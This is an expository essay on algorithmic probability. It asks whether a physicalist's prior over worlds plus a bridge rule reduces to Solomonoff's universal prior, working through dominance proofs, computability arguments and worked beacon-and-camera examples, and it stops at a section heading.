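# Does a prior over physical worlds reduce to a prior over observation sequences?

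## Predicting observations from physics or directly

The theory of inductive inference studies how to predict future data from past data. In its standard setting, symbols arrive one at a time, and a forecaster gives a probability to each symbol that might come next. For example, a camera on a harbour wall might film a beacon and write a bit to a file once a second, 1 if the beacon looks lit and 0 if it looks dark. The forecaster would use the bits so far to say how likely the next one is to be a 1.

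A physicalist forecaster starts with the harbour, where the beacon's lamp may be steady, blinking or about to burn out. The forecaster assigns each possibility a probability and works out what a camera with a given position and direction would record in each case. A second forecaster assigns probabilities directly to strings of bits, such as 1111 and 1010, without modelling the harbour.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known scheme for predicting sequences of observations directly. According to the *dominance argument*, the physicalist has no lasting advantage in prediction over this scheme. If the physicalist's beliefs about the world are right and a computer could in principle work with them, Solomonoff's predictions eventually become as accurate as the physicalist's.

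### Worlds, bridges and strings

An *observation sequence* is everything one observer perceives, coded as a string of symbols that grows with time, like the camera's file. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, uses such a file as the model for observers in general and suggests that signals from the optic and other sensory nerves could serve the same purpose in humans. Laboratory results enter the sequence only as pictures of instruments, because observers perceive the needle or the screen rather than the decaying atom.

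A *physical prior*, written Q, is a probability distribution over physical worlds, where a world includes its laws, its initial state and the outcome of every chance event. Hutter makes this exact by coding a universe as one very long string, something like a high-resolution film from the big bang to the end. In a small example, Q gives probability 3/4 to a world where the harbour beacon shines steadily and 1/4 to a world where it alternates between lit and dark, starting lit.

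To get a forecast from either world, the physicalist needs a *bridge rule*, written S, which takes a physical world and returns what the observer in it perceives, with certainty or with stated probabilities. The rule might be "1 whenever the beacon is lit" for a clean lens, or "1 with probability 0.9 when the beacon is lit" for a dirty one. The part of the rule that picks out which observer is meant is the *locator*, for example "the camera on the north wall" if there is another on the south wall. Locators can be short. Hutter notes that 33 bits are enough to single out one person among 7 billion.

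The bridge rule can contain most of the information in a theory, as an extreme example from Hutter shows. Write out the counting numbers in binary: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. The resulting string contains every finite string somewhere, so it contains a complete record of our universe, and a very short program prints it. But as a theory of everything, this program predicts nothing until someone adds where in the string to look, and that address takes about as many digits as the record itself. Ordinary science can also simplify a theory by making its bridge rule more complex, though to a lesser degree. Putting the Sun at the centre simplifies the planets' motions, but the bridge rule then has to convert those motions into positions as seen from Earth, a step that an Earth-centred model mostly avoids.

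Applying S to worlds drawn from Q yields the *induced distribution* P, which gives each string the observer might see a probability, found by adding up the contributions of all the worlds. With the clean lens, P gives 3/4 to the string 11 and 1/4 to the string 10. A *sequence prior* is a probability distribution defined over observation sequences without mentioning a world. Someone who has never heard of beacons could write down "3/4 for endless 1s, 1/4 for 1010 repeated forever" and have exactly the same numbers. The dispute arises because nobody could tell from the numbers alone which route produced them.

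### Why a forecast needs a prior

Data alone never determine the next bit. A file that reads 111 fits a steady lamp and a lamp that fails after three seconds equally well. Prediction also requires a *prior*, which ranks the possibilities by probability before the data come in.

A forecaster who wants to stay neutral might give all strings of the same length the same probability, so that each string of t bits gets 2<sup>−t</sup>. This treats each bit from the camera as a fair coin flip. The forecaster then can't learn from observations, even though the prior looks like the most open-minded one: after a million 1s in a row, the probability of another 1 is still one half. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, draws the usual Bayesian conclusion that a prior expresses assumptions about the data, which suit some circumstances and fail in others, and which no argument justifies absolutely.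 Solomonoff's prior interests people because its advocates present it as an exception.

*Conditioning* turns a prior into predictions. If p is the prior and x is the string so far, the probability that the next symbol is b is

p(b | x) = p(xb) / p(x),

where xb means x with b added at the end. In the harbour, P(1) is 1, because the beacon starts out lit in both worlds. After one observed 1, the probability of a second is P(11)/P(1) = 3/4. If the second bit is also a 1, the next prediction is P(111)/P(11) = 1, since only the steady beacon remains. The physicalist would describe this as crossing out the blinking world. The forecaster with the sequence prior would describe it as crossing out a string. The arithmetic is the same.

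### The universal prior

Solomonoff proposed mixing every distribution that a computer could handle instead of choosing a single one. A *computable measure* is a probability distribution whose value on any finite string a program can calculate to any desired precision. The fair coin, which assigns probability 2<sup>−t</sup> to each string of length t, is one example. No program can list all the computable measures and nothing else, so a mixture of exactly those is awkward to work with. Around 1970, Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's approach rigorous by using a larger class that a program can list. Describing that class requires two weaker notions.

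The first is the *semimeasure*, which is like a probability distribution over sequences except that the probabilities of a string's continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string. For example, a program might print a 1 and then toss two coins. If both land heads, it computes forever and prints nothing more. Otherwise it prints random bits. The string 1 then has probability 1, and the strings 10 and 11 have probability 3/8 each. The remaining 1/4 is the probability that the program prints nothing after the 1.

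The second notion is *lower semicomputable*. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below with increasing accuracy, even if there is no way to tell how close the approximations are. One example is the chance that a program written by coin tosses ever prints a 1. We can estimate it by running more programs for longer and adding up the probabilities of those that print a 1. The total never decreases, but there is no general way to tell how many slow programs have yet to print one.

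The mixture also needs weights, and these come from *K*, the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that describes an object. A self-delimiting program marks its own end, so no program is the beginning of another. A string of a million 1s has a small *K* because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a *K* of around a million. *K* depends on the programming language, but switching between any two languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for every object.

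The *universal prior*, M, is Solomonoff's weighted mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with more weight on those that have short descriptions:

M(x) = Σ<sub>ν</sub> 2<sup>−K(ν)</sup> ν(x),

where ν runs over the whole class. If one semimeasure takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20, the shorter one starts with 1,024 times the weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives essentially this definition, with K applied to each semimeasure's number in a fixed list. There is also a definition by way of a universal computer fed with random bits, and as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes, the two agree up to a constant factor. For the dominance argument a constant factor is harmless.

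The constant factor is harmless because the definition of dominance allows one. M *dominates* P if there is a positive constant c such that M(x) is at least c times P(x) for every string x. For example, an equal mixture of P and a fair coin dominates P with c = 1/2, however badly the coin predicts, because the mixture gives every string at least half the probability that P gives it.

*Log loss* scores a forecast as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so the loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8 and 0 for 1. *Regret* is one predictor's total log loss minus another's. Hutter compares two models of a file that holds the binary digits of π, which begin 1100100100001111. On those sixteen digits, the coin model's total log loss is 16 bits and that of a program that computes π is 0. The coin model's regret relative to the program is therefore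 16 bits, and it grows by 1 bit with each further digit.

The conditional probabilities along a string multiply, so the total log loss on x is −log<sub>2</sub> p(x), as Sterkenburg shows. A predictor that dominates P with constant c therefore has regret against P of at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/c) bits on any string. For the half-and-half averager, the regret is at most 1 bit.

### The argument step by step

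The dominance argument runs as follows.

1. The physical prior Q is computable.
2. The bridge rule S is computable.
3. So the induced distribution P is computable: a program can combine the program for Q with the program for S.
4. The universal prior M dominates P, because P is one of the items in the mixture and M(x) cannot fall below that item's weighted share.
5. So M's predictions converge to the physicalist's, with probability 1, if the observations really do come from P.

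The last step assumes that the physicalist is right about the harbour. If the physicalist is wrong, M is not guaranteed to come to agree, and nobody should want it to. The bound on regret still holds, because it applies to every string, whatever produced it. Over the whole life of the camera, the physicalist can beat M by at most a fixed number of bits. No program can compute M's predictions, so the argument concerns what a forecaster with unlimited computation would gain from thinking about worlds.

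The first two steps state their assumption of computability openly. The notation brings in three others without saying so.

S returns one observer's sequence, so the locator must already have specified which observer. If identical cameras film identical beacons in two distant harbours, a complete physical description of both harbours can still fail to determine which camera's file the forecaster is predicting.

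The bridge is stable, meaning that the same S applies from the first bit to the last. This becomes a problem if someone rewires the camera so that it outputs 0 for a lit beacon, or smashes it so that it outputs nothing.

The observer only watches, so P assigns probabilities to observations and does not represent the observer's actions. This description fits a camera bolted to a wall, but it fits a camera on a robot that chooses its own route less well, because what that camera films depends on where the robot turns.

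### Who holds what

Hutter developed most of this construction for a different purpose. In his scheme, one program generates the world and a second extracts a single observer's bits from it. Only the pair counts as a complete theory, and he selects the pair with the smallest combined length among those that reproduce the data so far. For worlds that involve real chance, he replaces the two programs with probability distributions, the Q and S used above.

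Hutter lists five assumptions behind the construction:

- the observer's experience is a single binary sequence ordered in time, and all other concepts derive from it;
- an objective world exists, independent of any particular observer;
- that world is computable;
- the observer is a computable process within it;
- the programs for world and observer are random picks, which he calls "universal self-sampling".

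The dominance argument keeps the assumptions of a single observation sequence, a computable world and a computable observer. It does not need self-sampling, because it works for any computable prior the physicalist chooses. Hutter does not treat the world as dispensable, because pairing it with an observer separates objective knowledge from subjective. He also suggests that a non-trivial world program in the best pair might count as evidence for an objective reality.

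Rob Bensinger rejects the idea that predicting a sequence is the right task for a reasoner that is part of the world. Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, argues that such a reasoner needs accurate beliefs about the world, including its own hardware, and a range of bridge hypotheses that it can test and revise. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) has a fictional opponent, Xia, give an early form of the dominance argument. AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent, which predicts with Solomonoff's prior and chooses actions to maximize expected reward. Xia argues that AIXI's hypotheses include every computable possibility, so if reasoning about physical worlds predicts better, AIXI will eventually favor a program that reasons that way. Bensinger replies that for every program that correctly models the reasoner's own body, there are simpler programs that match it on all past data but make wrong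 predictions about events the reasoner has never experienced, such as an anvil landing on its hardware.

In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a theory of agents whose hypotheses describe physical states and the computations those states carry out. They raised the argument as an objection to their own case. According to the objection, specifying how to find the right computer in the universe and translate its state into observations may take many bits, but Solomonoff's method should learn this quite fast because those bits add only a limited amount of predictive error. They doubt that the error stays so low for learners that could actually run.

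## How a physical prior and a bridge rule give a distribution over observations

The third step of the dominance argument is that if programs can calculate the physical prior Q and the bridge rule S, then a program can also calculate the induced distribution P. One program can take another's output as its input, but the proof must also show that the calculation of each probability ends, because a world can be infinitely long and the bridge rule may have to search a lot of it before it outputs anything.

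### Reading observations off a world

In Hutter's scheme for worlds without chance, a program q writes the world as an endless string of bits, u, and a program s turns u into the observation sequence, o. With UTM standing for a universal Turing machine, the textbook model of a general-purpose computer, this is

UTM(q) = u and UTM(s, u) = o.

Here s is the bridge rule, locator included. Suppose q writes 101010… for a beacon that alternates between lit and dark each second, and the camera takes a picture every two seconds. Then s copies every other bit, and the file reads 111…

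Most bridges would have to do far more than copy. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, notes that s may perform any computation on the world string. If u lists particle positions, s has to trace the light from the lamp to the lens before it can write a 1.

Whenever s needs a bit of u that q has not written yet, q runs until it writes that bit, and then s resumes. If q never writes it, the observation sequence ends there. A program can read only finitely many bits in a finite time, so if s writes its first n observations, they depend on only a finite part of the world. The rest of the proof relies on this.

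### Adding chance

With chance events, q and s give way to Q and S(o|u), the probability of observing o in world u. Hutter's formula for the induced distribution is

P(o) = Σ<sub>u</sub> S(o|u) Q(u).

Each world contributes its probability times the chance that its observer sees o. In the deterministic case, Q gives probability 1 to a single world. Under a trivial bridge, the observer sees the whole world exactly as it is, so P equals Q. Any sequence prior is therefore also an induced distribution, for a world that consists only of the file.

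The formula needs some care when worlds are endless. If a world contains a fair coin toss every second, each particular endless string has probability 0, and adding up zeros gives 0. The remedy is to work with finite fragments. Let Q(w) be the probability that the world begins with the fragment w. If the bridge involves no chance of its own, then

P(y) = Σ<sub>w</sub> Q(w),

where w runs over the shortest fragments from which the bridge writes y, possibly followed by more symbols. A fragment counts as shortest if no earlier part of it would have been enough. Without that restriction the sum would count some worlds more than once.

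A noisy bridge fits the same formula if we give it its own coin flips. Suppose a camera should report correctly with probability 0.9, which is 0.1110011… in binary. The flips (heads for 1, tails for 0) give the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1, and the camera reports correctly if that number is below 0.9. The first flip that differs from the corresponding digit of 0.9 determines whether the number is below 0.9, and this takes two flips on average. We can then interleave the flips with the world string and treat the bridge as exact. The combined string still has a computable distribution, because each flip only multiplies the probability by 1/2.

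### Why a program can calculate P

*Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin 2010), a translation of a 1971 dissertation, proves the step for any bridge that keeps producing output with probability 1 and never erases what it has written. A camera that only adds to its file meets the second condition.

Suppose we want the probability of a string y of n symbols, with an error of at most 2<sup>−k</sup>. The program works as follows.

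1. Take all 2<sup>m</sup> world fragments of m bits, starting with m = 1, and run the bridge on each of them for m steps.
2. Add up the probabilities of the fragments from which the bridge has written at least n symbols. Unless the total exceeds 1 − 2<sup>−(k+1)</sup>, raise m by one and start again.
3. Once it does, take the fragments whose output begins with y, calculate the probability of each to within 2<sup>−(m+k+1)</sup>, and add these up.

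The search in the second instruction must end. In almost every world the bridge writes n symbols after finitely many steps, so the total approaches 1 as m grows. (The program can calculate Q only approximately, so it uses underestimates here and sharpens them each time round.)

The answer has two sources of error. The program leaves out the worlds in which the bridge has not yet finished, and their combined probability is below 2<sup>−(k+1)</sup>. It also rounds the probabilities of up to 2<sup>m</sup> fragments, each by at most 2<sup>−(m+k+1)</sup>, which adds an error of at most 2<sup>−(k+1)</sup>. The total error is therefore below 2<sup>−k</sup>. Setting k = 10 keeps it below one in a thousand. If the search then stops at m = 20, the program adds up at most about a million fragments and needs the probability of each to within 2<sup>−31</sup>.

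A camera with a motion trigger shows why "almost every world" is the right condition. Suppose the camera writes a bit only when a ship passes, 1 if the ship has its lights on and 0 if not. A ship passes with probability 1/2 each hour, and 70% of ships have their lights on. The harbour might stay empty for ever, so no number of hours guarantees a first bit. But the chance that it is still empty after m hours is 2<sup>−m</sup>, so a world in which no ship ever comes, though possible, has probability 0 and doesn't affect the distribution. With k = 10, the program stops after considering 12 hours and puts the probability that the first bit is 1 at about 0.6998, close to the true value of 0.7.

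This procedure would be far too slow in practice. The number of fragments doubles with every extra bit, and the harbour would appear very late in a complete film of the universe. But computability puts no limit on running time, so the slowness doesn't affect the proof.

Levin's proof concerns strings of bits, and later work in computable analysis extends it to continuous spaces. The extension applies where a list of simple points comes as close as we like to every point, and a program can calculate the distances between the listed points. The real numbers qualify, with fractions as the simple points. *Effective symbolic dynamics, random points, statistical behavior, complexity and entropy* (Galatolo, Hoyrup and Rojas, 2008) states the general theorem that if a distribution is computable, and a program can calculate a map everywhere outside a suitable set of probability 0, then the distribution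 of the map's results is computable too. *Computability of probability measures and Martin-Löf randomness over metric spaces* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2007) shows that every computable distribution on such a space has an equivalent one on bit sequences, again ignoring a set of probability 0. The physicalist therefore loses nothing by coding worlds in such a space as bits, although whether real physics and sensors with sharp thresholds meet the theorem's conditions is a further question.

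### Bridges that can stall

Now suppose that after the first ship there is a 1/4 chance that the harbour closes permanently. For strings of two bits, the program waits until it has accounted for nearly all the probability, but the total never gets past 3/4, so the program never halts.

In this case we could repair the program by building the 1/4 into it, but no repair works in general. Suppose that after the first bit the camera writes another only if a program whose bits are chosen by coin tosses prints a 1. A program can then approximate the probability of a second bit, but only from below, even though both the harbour and the camera follow computable rules.

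A program can approximate the whole of P in the same way. It considers longer and longer fragments, runs the bridge for more and more steps, and adds the probability of each fragment from which the bridge has written y. P is therefore lower semicomputable. It is a semimeasure because worlds in which the bridge stalls right after y count towards P(y) but not towards P(y0) or P(y1). The universal prior's mixture includes P, so the next step of the dominance argument still works.

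The distribution over observations is still a lower semicomputable semimeasure even if the world program sometimes stops writing and the bridge sometimes stops reading. This follows from Levin's observation that running one such process on the output of another gives a process of the same kind.

The match also holds in the other direction. Sterkenburg describes machines that turn a stream of coin flips into a stream of output, and calls one "almost total" if it keeps producing output with probability 1. The almost total machines yield exactly the computable measures, and the machines in general yield exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. By a theorem of Levin's in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), any computable source that gives probability 0 to each individual infinite string can replace the coin flips. So a world of pure random noise can produce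 any of these distributions over observations, if the bridge rule contains all the regularity that we normally attribute to physics.

### A beacon behind a dirty lens

In a small example, a beacon is lit or dark with equal probability in the first second. Each second after that, it keeps its previous state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. The camera's lens is dirty, so each bit in the file is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The forecaster sees only the file.

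To find P(11), we go through the four things the beacon might do in two seconds.

| Beacon | Probability under Q | Chance that the camera writes 11 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| lit, lit | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.3645 |
| lit, dark | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.0045 |
| dark, lit | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.0045 |
| dark, dark | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.0045 |

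The products add up to P(11) = 0.378. By symmetry, P(1) = 0.5, so the probability of a second 1 after a first 1 is 0.378/0.5 = 0.756.

A physicalist would more likely infer the beacon's state first. Given a single observed 1, the probability that the beacon was lit at that moment is 0.9. The probability that it is lit a second later is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The next bit is then a 1 with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, which is again 0.756.

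The two methods keep giving the same forecasts as the file grows. After 11, the probability of another 1 is about 0.805, and it levels off at about 0.811 as the run of 1s continues. After 01, it is only about 0.605, even though the last bit is also 1. So a forecaster who has only the file can't rely on the latest bit alone. The physicalist can summarize the bits so far in one number, the probability that the beacon is lit. Someone who has never heard of beacons could track the same number as bookkeeping.

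An inverted sensor writes 0 for a lit beacon and 1 for a dark one, still with a 10% chance of error each time. With this sensor, "dark, dark" in the table has a 0.81 chance of producing 11, and "lit, lit" has a 0.01 chance. Both have prior probability 0.45, so P(11) is still 0.378.

The same holds for strings of every length. Swapping lit and dark throughout any history of the beacon gives a history with the same probability, because the beacon is equally likely to start lit or dark and equally likely to switch in either direction. The swapped history produces any given file through the inverted sensor with the same probability as the original produces it through the ordinary sensor. The sums for the two sensors therefore have the same terms in a different order. So the two physicalists always make identical forecasts, even though after a first 1 one of them gives probability 0.9 to the beacon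 having been lit and the other gives 0.1.

This depends on the symmetry of Q. If the beacon starts lit with probability 0.7, the ordinary sensor writes 1 first with probability 0.66 and the inverted one with probability 0.34. If we also change Q so that the beacon starts dark with probability 0.7, the inverted sensor's probability returns to 0.66. Relabelling the world and adjusting the bridge to match always leaves P unchanged.

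### Many laws and many bridges

So far the physicalist has known the laws and the bridge. A physicalist who is unsure can give each pair of a law and a bridge a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and take the weighted sum of the distributions they induce:

P(y) = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> P<sub>ij</sub>(y),

where P<sub>ij</sub> comes from law i and bridge j. The weights belong to pairs because some bridges make sense only under some laws. A rule for reading a camera's file is useless in a world without light.

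For example, suppose the lens is dirty as before, but the beacon may follow either of two laws. Under the first, it keeps its state with probability 0.9. Under the second, it is lit or dark at random each second, so every two-bit string has probability 0.25. With equal weights, P(11) is (0.378 + 0.25)/2 = 0.314, and the forecast for a second 1 after a first is 0.628. If the second bit is a 1, the weight of the first law rises from 0.5 to about 0.602, and the forecast for a third 1 is about 0.683. The physicalist is learning which law holds, and P already contains the resulting forecasts. We can also get the same 0.683 by dividing P(111) by P(11), without referring to either law.

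An infinite list of pairs also works if a program can produce each pair and its weight, and no bridge stalls. To find P(y) to within 2<sup>−k</sup>, the program goes down the list until the weights add up to more than 1 − 2<sup>−(k+1)</sup>. The remaining pairs can contribute at most 2<sup>−(k+1)</sup>, and the program calculates the contributions of the included pairs precisely enough that their combined error is also at most 2<sup>−(k+1)</sup>.

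Any program that lists every computable law and bridge must also list some that stall, as in the universal prior's mixture. P is then a lower semicomputable semimeasure.

The physicalist might also be unsure about the weights and want to average over different ways of choosing them. Different choices of weights produce different versions of Solomonoff's prior, called universal mixtures. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a weighted sum of all the universal mixtures is itself a universal mixture if every weight in the sum is positive and a program can approximate those weights from below.

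## Why the universal prior dominates every such distribution

The induced distribution P is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, even if the camera can stall, so it is one of the items in the universal prior's mixture. Dominance then takes one line. None of the terms is negative, so dropping every term except P's can only make the sum smaller:

M(x) = Σ<sub>ν</sub> 2<sup>−K(ν)</sup> ν(x) ≥ 2<sup>−K(P)</sup> P(x).

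The factor 2<sup>−K(P)</sup> does not depend on x, so it is the same for a file of ten bits as for one of ten billion. If P takes 10 bits to describe, M gives every string at least 1/1,024 of the probability that P gives it. M's total log loss therefore exceeds the physicalist's by at most K(P) bits. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, states the same inequality, up to a fixed factor, for the version of M that comes from feeding random bits to a universal computer.

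### The price of the physics and the bridge

The physicalist has one program for Q and another for S, but P needs a single program. The two can be joined directly because self-delimiting programs need no separator. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives an example with four letters whose codes are 0, 10, 110 and 111. No code is the beginning of another, so a reader can split 0111010110 only into 0, 111, 0, 10 and 110. If the codes were 10, 110, 1 and 0, the string 110 could be one letter, two or three.

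A program for P can therefore consist of a fixed opening part, which contains the procedure for combining a world with a bridge, followed by the shortest program for Q and the shortest program for S. If the opening part is c bits long, then

K(P) ≤ K(Q) + K(S) + c,

and so

M(x) ≥ 2<sup>−K(Q)−K(S)−c</sup> P(x).

M's regret is at most the description length of the physics plus that of the bridge, plus a constant that is the same for every physicalist. This is a case of the general rule, given in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007), that applying a computable function to an object raises its K by at most about the length of the function's description.

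The penalty counts the description of the distribution Q but not the chance events of the actual world. If a world contains a fair coin toss every second, a complete film of it has an enormous K, but "toss a fair coin every second" is a short description of the distribution. The penalty is also only an upper limit. A camera that faces a blank wall records only 0s, so K(P) is tiny however complex the harbour behind the camera is.

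### Why the mixture includes semimeasures

If no bridge ever stalls, a mixture of all the computable measures would dominate P just as well. Such a mixture exists because there are only countably many programs, but no program can list the computable measures.

Suppose a program could list all the computable measures. Then another program could write a file one bit at a time. To choose the i-th bit, it uses the i-th measure on the list to calculate, to within 0.1, the probability of the file so far followed by a 0 and the probability of the file so far followed by a 1. It then writes the bit with the smaller result. The two true probabilities add up to at most 1, so the i-th measure gives the first i bits a probability of at most 0.6. But the file is computable, so some measure on the list must give it probability 1, which is a contradiction.

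In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar *diagonal argument* against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, the argument shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Given any forecasting program, we can build a file by always writing the bit to which the program assigns the lower probability.

After n bits, of which n<sub>1</sub> were 1s, Laplace's rule gives the next 1 a probability of (n<sub>1</sub> + 1)/(n + 2). We can construct a sequence that it predicts badly by always writing the bit it gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The first forecast is 1/2, so we write 0. The rule then gives a 1 a probability of only 1/3, so we write 1. That brings the forecast back to 1/2, and the sequence continues 010101… forever. A beacon that alternates between dark and lit produces this sequence,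 and Laplace's rule incurs at least 1 bit of log loss on every symbol.

A better forecaster would predict this pattern but fail in the same way on some other computable file. We could build a harbour that produces such a file, with a computer that runs the forecaster and sets the beacon to whichever state the forecaster gives the lower probability. The physics is computable and the bridge is simple, so M dominates the resulting P. M therefore cannot be computable. Hutter proves more generally that no computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures.

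Levin's larger class can be listed, because a program can list the machines that produce its members without checking which of them stall. M is therefore lower semicomputable too, so it belongs to the class it mixes. Putnam's construction doesn't lead to a contradiction here, because it requires computing which bit M makes less likely, and a program can compute only lower bounds on M's values.

M's forecasts are ratios of those values, and Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate the forecasts even from below. If a program could, it could also write 1s to a file until its approximation proved that M's forecast for another 1 exceeded 1/2, then write a 0, and repeat this forever. The file would be computable, so M's probability for the correct next digit would have to approach 1. Yet M would give each of infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2.

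Sterkenburg is sceptical about what the larger class of semimeasures achieves. He thinks semimeasures look like a formal necessity, and that someone willing to accept an uncomputable predictor could use the mixture of computable measures instead. This is a fair point about the dominance argument as long as every bridge keeps producing output. The larger class is useful because it covers cameras that might stop and because a program can approximate M from below.

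### The physicalist's whole prior

A physicalist who is unsure about the laws or the bridge uses a weighted sum of induced distributions, written here with a single index h for each pair of a law and a bridge:

P\*(x) = Σ<sub>h</sub> w<sub>h</sub> P<sub>h</sub>(x).

M dominates each P<sub>h</sub>, but the constant depends on h and can be arbitrarily close to 0. A mixture over a class of distributions also need not belong to that class, as *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* points out. So we need a separate proof that M dominates P\*.

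Let K(h) be the length of the shortest description of the pair h, and suppose that some constant C satisfies w<sub>h</sub> ≤ C × 2<sup>−K(h)</sup> for every h. Then

P\*(x) ≤ C × Σ<sub>h</sub> 2<sup>−K(h)</sup> P<sub>h</sub>(x).

The weights 2<sup>−K(h)</sup> add up to at most 1, as they do for any self-delimiting code. (For the four codes above, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.) A program can approximate each weight from below by finding shorter and shorter descriptions of h. The sum on the right is therefore a lower semicomputable semimeasure. M dominates this sum by the one-line argument, so M also dominates P\*.

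The condition holds whenever a program can approximate the physicalist's weights from below. According to Hutter, a C of about 2<sup>K(w)</sup> is then enough, where K(w) is the length of the shortest program for the weighting scheme. For example, a physicist might halve the weight of a law for each extra kind of particle. M's regret against that physicist includes the bits needed to describe this preference, counted once however many hypotheses it affects.

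The result can fail if the weights are uncomputable. M's probabilities for the 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits add up to at most 1, so at least one string has probability at most 2<sup>−n</sup>. Let r<sub>n</sub> be the first such string in alphabetical order, and let h<sub>n</sub> be the hypothesis that the file consists of r<sub>n</sub> followed by 0s forever. If each h<sub>n</sub> has weight 1/(n(n + 1)), the weights add up to 1.

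Each h<sub>n</sub> describes a computable file, so M dominates each one separately. But P\* gives r<sub>n</sub> a probability of at least 1/(n(n + 1)), and M gives it at most 2<sup>−n</sup>. For n = 20, P\* exceeds M by a factor of at least 2,496, so M's regret is at least 11 bits. For n = 40, the factor is at least 670 million and the regret at least 29 bits. Both grow without limit as n increases, so no single constant covers every n.

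M would still learn whichever of these files was the real one. The physicalist's advantage comes from knowing the strings r<sub>n</sub> in advance, and no program can print a list of them.

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber studies priors over complete histories of the universe and finds it plausible that a program's successive estimates of the probabilities eventually converge, even if they rise and fall along the way. The weights above meet this looser standard. To find r<sub>n</sub>, a program can start with the first string of n bits and move to the next whenever it finds that M's value for the current string exceeds 2<sup>−n</sup>. It changes its answer only finitely often, though it can't detect which change is the last. Hutter proves that no semimeasure that meets the looser standard dominates all the measures that meet it, so replacing M with a larger mixture wouldn't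 solve the problem in general.

### The converse

Now suppose that the physicalist allows every computable bridge, including those that might stall, and gives every pair of a law and a bridge a positive weight that a program can approximate from below. One of the allowed bridges ignores the world. It tosses its own coins, feeds the results to a universal computer and copies the output into the file. Whatever happens in the harbour, the distribution of the file is then M, up to a constant factor. If the pairs that contain this bridge have a total weight of w, then

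P\*(x) ≥ w × M(x),

again up to that factor. So P\* dominates M, and M dominates P\*. The ratio between them stays between two positive constants on every string, and the physicalist's prior is itself a universal prior.

P\* exactly equals the output distribution of some universal computer fed with random bits, leaving aside the value for the empty string. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) proves this for any mixture of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures with positive weights that a program can approximate from below. P\* is such a mixture because, for every semimeasure in the class, there is a bridge that generates it regardless of the world. If the weights shrink with description length, we can picture a computer that reads a program for the physics, then a program for the bridge, then coin flips.

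A prior can dominate M without being a universal mixture. Wood and colleagues show that under every universal mixture, a sequence that has reached length n ends there with probability at least a constant times 2<sup>−K(n)</sup>. A physicalist might be certain that the camera will write its first bit but otherwise use a universal prior. This prior still dominates M, but it isn't a universal mixture because it gives the sequence no chance of ending at length 0. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, notes that the same can be done for any fixed number of initial bits. The difference doesn't matter for convergence, which requires only dominance.

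### Apricots and tiles

The converse relies on letting bridges be as complicated as we like, which Bensinger warns against. He argues that we could then justify a universe that consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. But if we insist too strongly on simple bridges, we end up with a world of objects shaped like our mental states.

Giving less weight to long descriptions does not rule out the apricot. Its bridge can contain a simulation of the real harbour and the real camera, which takes about K(Q) + K(S) bits to describe. If each pair has the weight 2<sup>−K(Q)−K(S)</sup>, the apricot's disadvantage in bits is at most the length of the shortest description of an apricot, plus a constant. Observations can't increase that disadvantage, because the apricot and its bridge induce the same P as the real harbour and camera.

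Suppose the harbour takes 100 bits to describe and the camera 50. The table omits constants and assigns zero bits to the apricot and the rule "copy the world". Its last column gives the result if the physicalist counts each bit of the bridge twice.

| World | Bridge | Bits for world | Bits for bridge | Total | Total with bridge counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | camera | 100 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
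| apricot | simulated harbour and camera | 0 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| nothing but the file | copy the world | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

If the bridge is counted once, the three worlds tie. Counting it twice puts the apricot world 100 bits behind the harbour world, but it also puts the world consisting only of the file 50 bits ahead of the harbour world. Both schemes give every pair a positive weight, so P\* is a universal prior either way.

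Another of Bensinger's examples has a less extreme trade-off between simple physics and a simple bridge, and observations can distinguish between the two hypotheses. An imaginary reasoner called Cai believes it is the central tile of a three-by-three grid. Tiles are white, black or gray, and Cai perceives its four neighbours as patches of yellow, cyan or magenta. On the first hypothesis, each shade always produces the same colour, but the laws of the grid are complicated: adjacent gray and white tiles swap shades, and in certain arrangements white tiles turn black or black tiles turn white. On the second, gray tiles to the north look cyan and those elsewhere look magenta. This exception complicates the bridge, but the swapping rule is then the only law needed.

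Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different colours from then on. If the extra laws take 20 bits and the exception in the bridge takes 12, the hypothesis with the simpler physics starts with 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 times the weight of its rival. A few more observations could reverse that. M's mixture includes the distributions induced by both hypotheses, so its predictions can shift toward whichever one the observations favour.

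### Restricting the bridges

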